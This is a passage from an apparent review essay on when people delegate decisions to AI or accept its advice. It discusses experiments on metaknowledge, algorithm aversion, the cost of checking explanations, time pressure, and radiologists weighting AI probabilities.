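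This advantage held when the researchers lowered the photographs' resolution to make the task harder. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone were right 48% of the time. An AI that deferred whenever its score was below 50% would still have reached about 63%.

### Reluctance that self-knowledge would not cure

Fügener and colleagues also conclude that their workers were not averse to the AI, because the workers delegated more when they felt less certain and far more once they had a rule. This shows that the workers were willing to take advice, but it is weaker evidence that they had no reluctance to begin with, and another experiment in the paper gives reason to doubt that.

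In February 2021, 141 workers saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. They scored 54.4% and delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for a group without this feedback. At least half of each group delegated no more than one photograph in 100. A worker who delegated every photograph would have scored 77%, earned over a dollar more on average and saved most of an hour's work. Workers could have seen this from a rough idea of how often they were right overall, without knowing which photographs were hard.

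Effort cannot explain this, because delegating was easier. Some workers may have greatly overestimated themselves despite the feedback. Others may have enjoyed the task, or thought they were supposed to do the classifying themselves and might not get paid if they delegated it. The researchers describe workers recruited during the pandemic as more careless than usual, but careless workers had the most to gain from delegating.

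### If the AI were far more accurate

Today's AI would do much better on ordinary photographs than a classifier from the mid-2010s. If it were right 99% of the time, deferring to people could add at most one percentage point to its accuracy. People would also hardly need metaknowledge to delegate well, since they should hand over any photograph unless they were more than 99% sure of their answer, and even the most confident workers were right only 87% of the time.

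Reluctance to delegate would matter much more. If people still delegated only 13% of the photographs, they would score about 79%, or 20 points below the AI alone. In the original experiments, that gap was two or three points. The 87% result for deferring therefore applies to a person and an AI of similar ability with different weaknesses. Such pairs will still exist wherever the person has information that the AI lacks, but the benefit will not be the same size on tasks where the AI is simply better.

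### Giving people better information about themselves

If mistaken beliefs are the problem, better information should help. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to judge whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age, education, occupation and working hours. One group could see how income varied with these characteristics, which helps people judge the case themselves. A second group could see how the AI's accuracy varied with the same characteristics. A third group had both kinds of information and a fourth had neither.

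Giving people only the income data or only the AI's record made little difference, but giving them both raised the combined accuracy of the person and the AI by 7.2 percentage points over the group given neither. People given only the income data delegated about 1.8 fewer cases out of 12 than those given only the AI's record, probably because they felt better able to judge for themselves. Choosing well requires knowing how both the person and the AI will do, so learning about only one may just make people favour that one.

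Participants who saw the AI's record also reported a higher mental load, whether or not they also had the income data. The experiment does not measure effort and accuracy on a common scale, so it cannot show whether the extra accuracy was worth the effort.

Explanations can correct beliefs less directly. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four flats. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10%. For each flat, the agents could delegate the prediction to an AI without seeing what it predicted. Half of them first saw charts of how the AI's predictions generally depended on features such as living space and construction year.

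Agents without the charts expected to be right 54.2% of the time and were right 10.8% of the time. The charts reduced this overconfidence from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points, mainly by lowering agents' estimates of their own accuracy. Delegation rose from 41% to 54%, and the average error of the final predictions fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.

When the agents could see a flat's details before choosing whether to delegate, they did better with the charts because they kept more suitable flats. They had apparently not learned to price flats better, since the charts did not improve their predictions on the flats they kept when they had to choose before seeing any details.

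The agents still kept too many flats instead of delegating them to the AI. The AI alone had an average error of about €114,000, and assigning each flat to the agent or the AI, whichever would do better, would have reduced this only to €92,000. When an AI is this much better than the agents, delegating everything comes close to the best possible result.

A second experiment, with 200 people who worked in finance and insurance, shows that people may have only a rough sense of which decisions they can make well. They predicted whether borrowers had repaid loans. In an earlier test, people were right about 80.5% of the easier loans and 46.2% of the harder ones. Without explanations, participants' confidence was 69.8% for the easier loans and 67.5% for the harder ones, and with explanations it was 66.2% and 61.0%. The gap in confidence more than doubled, but it was still only about 5 percentage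 points, compared with 34 for accuracy.

Participants in both experiments had to make every prediction themselves, even for the cases they delegated, so they could not have delegated to save effort. Their choices must have reflected their beliefs and preferences. Estate agents without the charts expected the AI to be right 63.8% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than themselves, yet they delegated fewer than half of the flats. They may have believed they could pick out the ones they would get right, or they may have preferred to do the pricing themselves.

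The same explanations could do harm if the person were a better judge than the AI, because people might lose justified confidence in their own judgment. The effects occurred mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own, and people cannot tell from that difference alone who is wrong.

Using AI can also distort people's sense of their own ability. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports that when people solved logical reasoning problems with AI, their performance improved but their ability to judge it did not. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews such evidence and concludes that language models can improve people's short-term results while making their self-assessments less accurate. Someone who has mostly worked with AI may therefore find it harder to say which cases they could handle without it.

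### Receiving the cases an AI defers

In the photograph experiments, no one knew that an AI had chosen their work. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing this changes how people perform. Using the method of Raghu and colleagues, they trained an AI on past human answers to predict which distorted photographs people would classify correctly. The AI deferred a photograph when it predicted that people would do better. Each of the 196 participants classified 20 photographs. One group knew that an AI had deferred the photographs to them, another received deferred photographs without being told, and a third received a random selection.

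| | Told about the AI | Not told | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

Knowing about the AI made no detectable difference. This supports the common assumption in work on deferral that people answer deferred cases much as they would have answered them anyway. The person and the AI together scored 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI deferred only about one photograph in six.

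Hemmer and colleagues attribute the better performance partly to greater confidence, but participants rated their confidence after the task. The AI had chosen their photographs because people tend to get them right, so doing well may have made participants more confident, rather than the reverse. The AI would have scored only 60% on those photographs.

The experiment doesn't show that people enjoy handling the cases an algorithm leaves to them. A radiologist whose software handles all the easy images may be left with cases that are hard for everyone. A ten-minute session is also too short to reveal fatigue.

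### Experts who could silence the AI

People with more at stake and more practice may choose better. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised 24 quiz matches in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, chose AI teammates from a pool of 16. Players both delegated to the AI teammates and took advice from them.

In the first kind of question, a moderator read out clues from hardest to easiest, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and an early wrong one lost 5. The AIs answered without anyone checking them first, but a team could mute an AI for the rest of the match. Delegating was therefore the default, whereas workers in the photograph experiments had to press a button to delegate each case.

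The researchers examined 387 decisions about muting and estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and that these teams captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every AI would perform. But in 73% of cases the teams muted an AI later than would have been best, often after it had already lost them points. In 18% they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average.

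For the second kind of question, a team gave its own answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of the two would have scored 77.6%. Teams dropped a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could happen, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%.

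The same players thus tended to leave an AI on too long when delegating, but to follow AI advice slightly too little. In both cases, they leaned towards whatever would happen if they did nothing, which explains the pattern better than a general liking or dislike of AI would.

Seeing the AI's answer also reduces the need for metaknowledge, because a player may recognise a correct answer they would never have thought of. But when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams that used the confidence scores to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time.

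Unlike the workers who received feedback on photographs, these teams improved. When the AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The players could discuss each AI's record and had reason to care about it. However, Gor and colleagues wrote questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, and the AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players would probably have less to contribute if the AIs ran on current models.

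### Trust minus self-confidence

An older line of research explains delegation by comparing people's trust in automation with their confidence in themselves. In 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or automatically. People generally used the automatic controls when their trust was greater than their self-confidence, and worked by hand when it wasn't, although individuals also had their own preferences.

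The data from Spitzer and colleagues fit this account. Before each choice, their participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to the case, from 0% to 100%. With the other rating held constant, a 10-point increase in the AI's rating roughly doubled the odds that a participant would delegate, and a 10-point increase in the participant's own rating cut the odds by about 60%. Participants' confidence in themselves therefore affected delegation at least as much as their trust in the AI.

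Trust and self-confidence are roughly a person's estimates of p_a and p_h in the basic rule, but comparing them leaves out effort. In the earlier example, delegating saved 0.8 units of effort. If a correct decision is worth 10 units, the person should delegate unless their self-confidence exceeds their trust by at least 8 percentage points. If it is worth 20 units, the margin is 4 points. Someone who picks whichever seems more accurate, themselves or the algorithm, will do too many small tasks themselves, even if both estimates are perfect.

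### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Participants chose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

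This looks like a mistaken belief, since the participants had evidence that the algorithm was better and drew the wrong conclusion from it. But reacting more strongly to a machine's mistake can be rational. An algorithm that misreads an image will misread every copy of it, whereas a person who misreads it may have been distracted. That could justify caution about using the algorithm on new kinds of cases, but not ignoring its better record on the same kind of case.

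Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that, across several estimation tasks, people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers called this tendency algorithm appreciation. It was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise.

The findings are compatible. As Fügener and colleagues point out, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people react more strongly to algorithms' errors than to human ones, not that they dislike algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues' main comparison was between two outside advisers, whereas someone deciding whether to delegate usually compares the algorithm with themselves. A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both, as most participants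 did in Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiment.

Recent reviews suggest that aversion to AI is small on average and depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to a human is more favourable than one to AI only about 56% of the time. They argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

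Qin and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which MIT Sloan summarises, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They avoid it when they think it is less capable. Much of people's apparent liking or dislike for AI may therefore be a belief about its ability, which can be wrong.

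The word "aversion" can hide the difference between ignoring evidence that an algorithm performs better and not having such evidence. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) includes "softer" forms, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about who performs better. Showing these people evidence might be enough to change their minds.

People may be averse to algorithms' advice partly because it takes more effort to evaluate. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to look for fractures in X-rays with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. They took longer to respond when they thought it came from an algorithm, which could reflect the extra effort. But they may also have taken longer because they were reluctant to agree, and response times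 alone do not show whether the effort or the reluctance comes first.

### What control is worth

Some people may understand the accuracies and the effort perfectly well and still want to decide. If keeping control is worth k to them, they should delegate only when

V(p_a − p_h) + c_h − c_a > k.

In the earlier example, delegating a decision worth 10 units gained 0.3. A worker who values control at 0.5 should keep that decision. An employer who doesn't value the worker's control would call this under-delegation, although the worker has made no mistake.

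Economists have evidence that k is often above zero. In 2014, Bartling, Fehr and Herz gave people a choice between making a decision and leaving it to someone else, then separately measured how much the same people valued the gambles that each choice produced. Most gave up some expected value to keep the decision. The other party was a person, so the experiment shows that people value control in general but doesn't test whether they especially mind losing it to a machine. How much people give up may vary with the subject of the decision. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments with 841 people on how they trade control against better outcomes in financial and romantic matters.

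Experiments on delegation rarely isolate k, because a refusal to delegate shows how much a person values control only if we know their beliefs. If an estate agent thinks the AI is more accurate, saves no effort by delegating and still handles the flat personally, the agent is giving up expected accuracy to keep control. An agent who thinks the AI is less accurate may refuse for that reason alone, so the refusal isn't evidence of a preference for control. Experimenters could isolate k better by telling people how accurate they and the AI are, equalising the work, and raising the bonus for delegating until they agreed to do it.

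Designers can sometimes give people a little control over an algorithm without losing much accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in experiments that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some say more than they wanted to correct errors.

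Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 points on average and a person's by 15. Letting the person adjust each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 2 points can raise its average error to 12 at most. Allowing these adjustments is worthwhile if the person would otherwise insist on their own forecasts, but it wastes accuracy and effort if they would have accepted the algorithm's forecasts unchanged.

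## Experiments that change the cost of thinking or checking

The estate agents who could delegate flats to an AI still had to price every flat themselves, so delegating saved them no work. To test the models of cognitive cost directly, an experimenter has to make thinking or checking easier or harder and see whether reliance changes. If the models are right, people should accept more of an AI's mistakes when checking takes more effort, and fewer when a mistake has worse consequences for them.

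### Mazes with easy and hard explanations

In most experiments, people who saw an AI's explanation accepted at least as many wrong answers as people who did not, although many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch the AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) suggests that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task itself. For instance, someone checking an AI's account of a passage still has to read the passage.

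They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online workers. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

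When people saw only the answer, they accepted more mistakes on mazes of 25 by 25 squares than on mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the route made no difference on the 10 by 10 mazes, which are easy to solve without help, and no clear difference on the 25 by 25 mazes, where the researchers had predicted one. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced overreliance substantially. The paper reports a model coefficient of 1.74 for this effect. If that is in log-odds, as the pattern of results suggests, highlighting cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 80%.

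Another group received the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which contains the same information as the line but is tedious to trace. At every maze size, these people accepted about as many mistakes as those given no explanation.

In the experiment on pay, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. A perfect check would raise the chance of being right by 20 percentage points, so it was worth 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the study's basic rate of pay, people would earn those amounts in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds. The larger bonus reduced the odds of overreliance by about 60%, on the same reading of the coefficients.

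The effect of the bonus is the best evidence in the paper that people choose how hard to check. A highlighted route could reduce overreliance even if people made no such choice, because the same quick look at the maze would reveal more mistakes. The bonus doesn't change the maze or the explanation, so it can only work by changing what people do.

The last experiment used the method described at the start to measure how much reward participants would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between solving a maze without an explanation for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, a difference worth roughly 2 cents. But the published rule for adjusting the offers has a flaw or a misprint. Under that rule, someone who took the explanation every time would end at an offer of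 about 33 credits instead of close to zero, so the method may understate how much some people valued explanations.

All the explanations in these experiments made the AI's mistakes visible, which real explanations often fail to do. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer, but an AI that could mark its mistakes so clearly could also correct them.

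Chatbot explanations are often more like the written directions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to whether people notice when an AI adviser invents facts. Cited sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, which the review attributes to easier checking. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

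General warnings did little. For example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular AI tends to fail worked better. This makes sense if checking takes effort, because a specific warning helps people decide which answers to check, while a general one leaves every answer as hard to check as before. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that most of the studies recorded whether people relied on an answer, not whether they doubted or checked it, so how the warnings affected doubt and checking is largely guesswork.

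### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this, called cognitive forcing functions. People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

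The three methods had similar effects, so the table combines them. The researchers did not report the third row, but it follows approximately from the first two.

| Share of people who found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

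Forcing people to think reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But it also seems to have led people to reject some correct suggestions, and because these were three times as common as wrong ones, overall accuracy hardly changed. If the differences in the table stayed the same for a more accurate AI, forced thinking would lower accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough because it depends on the 5-point loss in the last row, which is itself a rough figure. Still, these methods look better suited to the few cases where the AI is likely to be wrong than to every case, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using them that way.

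Participants rated the designs that forced them to think as more complex. With the designs they liked and trusted most, they also tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. This is a problem for anyone who chooses between designs by asking users. But the average ratings differed less than this suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 without forced thinking and 3.62 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

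The benefits went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the other half, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Both halves became better at spotting the right ingredient, but choosing the best replacement took further thought. In terms of the cost models, an obstacle can stop someone from accepting an answer immediately, but it does not make the thinking that follows easier.

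### Time pressure and competing tasks

Deadlines make attention scarcer without changing the task. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), participants prescribed medicines for imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's recommendation before answering, some saw it only after answering on their own, and some had a random mix of the three.

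In the larger experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer on each puzzle to add time pressure and some without. Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster than the other groups and accepted more of its mistakes. Without time pressure, the groups did not differ in this way.

A smaller experiment, with 159 people, gave less clear results. The timer switched on or off every five minutes. People changed how they worked when they first came under time pressure, but carried on in much the same way after the timer disappeared. If they had recalculated the costs each time, they would have slowed down again, so habit seems to matter as well.

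People who accepted many of the AI's mistakes in the first half of the session also did so in the second half. In the group with a mix of arrangements, people who accepted few mistakes were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. Swaroop and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation second to people who over-rely on the AI, since this slows them down and can make them more accurate.

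A second task also raises the cost of attention. In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) had people track several moving targets on a screen and let them hand over as many as they liked to an algorithm. People were willing to hand over some of the targets. In a follow-up, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, people were more willing when they could use the attention they saved for another task, and when they knew what the algorithm could do. The basic rule predicts both effects, because a second task raises c_h and better information can raise a person's estimate of p_a.

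A heavier workload had a similar effect in Snyder, Keppler and Leider's *Algorithm Reliance* (2026), a laboratory experiment in which participants recommended jokes to customers with an algorithm's help. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Their recommendations were better than those of people without an algorithm when they had the better algorithm, but slightly worse when they had the worse one.

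But accepting advice did not always save time. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, which describes the same research, says that the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the algorithm's recommendations to decide quickly. This is hard to explain if people accept advice only to save effort. Perhaps the participants still wanted to check that the advice was right, or felt that a quick decision would be careless.

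Boyacı and colleagues predict that a machine's input can make people work harder when they are short of time. The machine in their model reports only one fact, which can leave people with more to think about. Swaroop and colleagues' AI recommended a complete answer, so these results don't necessarily contradict the prediction.

For recommendations, the same entropy model predicts that time pressure will increase reliance on the AI. Suppose two answers are equally likely and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the information cost, λ, is 0.5, a person will keep thinking until they are 88% sure. If time pressure raises λ to 1, being 73% sure is enough, so the person accepts the AI's answer immediately. They start doing so when λ reaches about 0.72. The experiments on time pressure therefore support this prediction, but they do not test the model's more surprising prediction about extra effort.

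An experimenter could test that by giving participants under time pressure a long series of cases in which the correct answer is nearly always no, and giving half of the participants one accurate fact about each case. If the model is right, those with the extra fact should spend more time thinking in total. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study reported less mental demand with AI than without it, but that AI also suggested complete answers, and nobody could do the task well by giving the same answer every time.

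### When the AI offers no advice

If advice takes effort to evaluate, offering less of it might make people more willing to consider the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions of 455 people who each faced eight personal finance questions. In one group, the AI advised on every question. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of questions 3 to 6. Both groups then received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

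| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between self-described experts and non-experts, but the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among the experts to a lighter cognitive burden, since they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions.

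This explanation is plausible, but the design allows others. On two questions, one group received no advice while the other was advised to choose an alternative that was no better than the best option. This may have irritated confident people and made them less likely to accept later advice, even if evaluating advice took no effort. The researchers also told the first group that the AI gave advice only when it would help, although it withheld advice at random. That claim could have made the remaining advice seem more valuable. Participants rated their cognitive burden after making all their decisions, so resisting the advice might have made some remember the task as harder.

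More acceptance did not necessarily mean better decisions, because each question had two equally good options, and when someone had already chosen one of them, the AI recommended the other. The experiment does show that withholding advice on one case can affect what people do on the next. Deferral rules that weigh each case separately do not account for this effect.

### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems that invite a quick but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI, and did so on more than half of the problems. Hidden instructions determined whether the AI answered correctly. Compared with people who had no AI, participants scored 25 percentage points higher when the AI was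 right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

By these figures, access to the AI improves accuracy as long as the AI is right more than 37.5% of the time. Accepting a good AI's answers with little scrutiny could therefore be a sensible way to save effort. The 15-point loss shows that people missed mistakes they would have avoided on their own, but looking for such mistakes may not be worth the effort when they are rare.

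Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to rule out sensible reliance on AI by using one that was nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

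Without a penalty for mistakes, there is little reason to decline, since a guess might be right. The researchers therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, which makes answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The results of the first experiment with these payments were:

| With payments | No AI | AI available |
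|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 33% | 17% |
| Answered wrongly | 46% | 81% |
| Average loss per question | 1.3 cents | 6.4 cents |

Both groups would have done better by declining every question, but the AI made the loss about five times as large. People with AI also gave half as many correct answers as people without it, so the AI replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

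Even so, this is better evidence that people were mistaken about the AI than that they gave up on judgement. They assumed that an AI that is often right about other things would be right about these details too. They had no feedback, and the researchers had chosen questions on which the AI would fail. When there were payments, people with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, and anyone who was really 74% sure should have answered.

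Effort seems to have mattered as well. With payments, participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their answers became more accurate. If they had believed that the AI was the best source, higher stakes would not have given them a reason to consult it less. They may have thought harder, or looked the answers up elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. But payments did not restore people's willingness to decline. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that neither payments nor time pressure eliminated cognitive surrender in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

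### Savings that people misjudge

People can weigh time and effort sensibly and still choose badly if they misjudge how much of each a task will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the predicted and actual savings from using a chatbot on 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text. They asked 600 people to predict the time and effort the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who had to use a chatbot.

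| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Effort without AI (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (7-point scale) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. They judged their own speed well but overlooked the time it took to use the tool. Entering the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, so a faster or more accurate AI would not remove most of the delay. Kirlik's helicopter pilots faced the same problem with an autopilot that took too long to engage.

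When the algorithm is less accurate than the person, someone who counts only the time saved, and overestimates it sevenfold, will set the break-even point in the basic rule seven times too high.

However, using AI did reduce effort, by 0.62 points compared with the 0.90 people expected. Yu and colleagues describe using AI on such tasks as inefficient, but it may be a reasonable choice for someone who dislikes mental effort more than waiting.

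In a separate experiment, 498 people chose whether to use the chatbot, and they used it on 47% of the tasks. When asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, people chose AI for only 33%. The researchers take this as a sign that people underestimate how much they use AI. But people were stating a preference rather than predicting their use, and the chatbot was on the same page as the task, which made it easier to use than they may have imagined. Some participants also used it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

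Using AI on two tasks did not correct the mistake. In a third experiment, with 592 people, participants required to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next two, compared with 27.7% for those who had first worked alone. The group required to use AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. This effect may fade, since the researchers measured it only minutes later and nobody told the participants how long they had taken.

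Overall, the evidence suggests that people respond to the costs they perceive. Reliance changed in the direction that the models predict when a highlighted route made checking visibly easier, a bonus made mistakes more expensive, or a timer made attention scarcer. But people misjudge costs that are harder to notice, such as the minute it takes to ask a chatbot a small question, and they misjudge the AI's accuracy when nothing reveals its mistakes. A model that uses the true costs and accuracies can therefore predict whether a change will make people delegate more or less, but it may be badly wrong about how much they will delegate.

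## Experiments that compare dividing cases with giving advice on all of them

If people see an AI's answer to every case, they have to decide each time how much to trust it. A system could spare them much of this effort by deciding some cases itself and leaving the rest to them. In the photograph experiments, an AI that deferred some cases to people did better than either people or the AI alone. But no one saw the AI's answer before giving their own, so these results don't show whether dividing cases is better than giving advice on all of them.

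### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; earlier version 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw the image alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

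The AI had been trained on 224,316 X-rays, and its only input for each case was the image. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. Their main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to them, but were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

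The average combines two opposite effects, because radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Reduced effort probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, since an uncertain prediction gives people little reason to try less hard, and the radiologists spent slightly longer on each case with the AI than without it.

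### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes in how radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own. To compare the radiologists' answers with Bayes' rule, the researchers estimated two exponents in

reported odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^b × (own odds)^d.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's reading is if the finding is present than if it is absent. Under Bayes' rule, both exponents are 1. The researchers found that d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have under Bayes' rule.

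The radiologists also treated this evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist who notices a shadow puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow, so it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence would multiply their odds by 3.9 and arrive at 62%. Giving that evidence a quarter of its weight reduces the error, but the radiologist still arrives at 38%.

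Now suppose the AI gives 1%, based on something the radiologist missed. The probability should fall to about 4%, but with so little weight on the AI it falls only to 19%. (Both examples set d to 1.)

Underweighting alone could not make the AI harmful, because radiologists would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Counting the same evidence twice can move them in the wrong direction, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this was a risk in 22.5% of assessments. In the quarter of assessments where their model predicts a benefit, the AI brought radiologists 9.5 percentage points closer to the correct answer. In the others, it moved them 3 or 4 points further away, which nearly cancelled the gain.

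### Assigning each X-ray to one reader

The researchers then simulated a system that uses the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees that probability. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding.

For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. When a missed finding costs $100, a radiologist's reading is worth its cost only if it prevents the equivalent of one missed finding in every ten cases. When a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should read about half the cases, mostly without the AI's help. Compared with having radiologists read every case alone, the most accurate division of cases reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 of reading time per case.

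This division makes up for the radiologists' mistakes in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, the best system would show them the AI's probability on the cases they read, so better training could change the recommendation.

The time saving is also less certain than it looks, because the simulation handles one finding at a time. A radiologist who still has to check the same X-ray for other findings saves little time. As in Raghu and colleagues' study, nobody read a list made up only of deferred cases.

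### Designing a division from one curve

Two of the same economists, Agarwal and Moehring, worked with Alexander Wolitzky on a way to predict how people will perform under a division of cases that nobody has tried. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* considers questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI's probabilities are calibrated, which means that when it rates statements as 70% likely to be true, 70% of them are.

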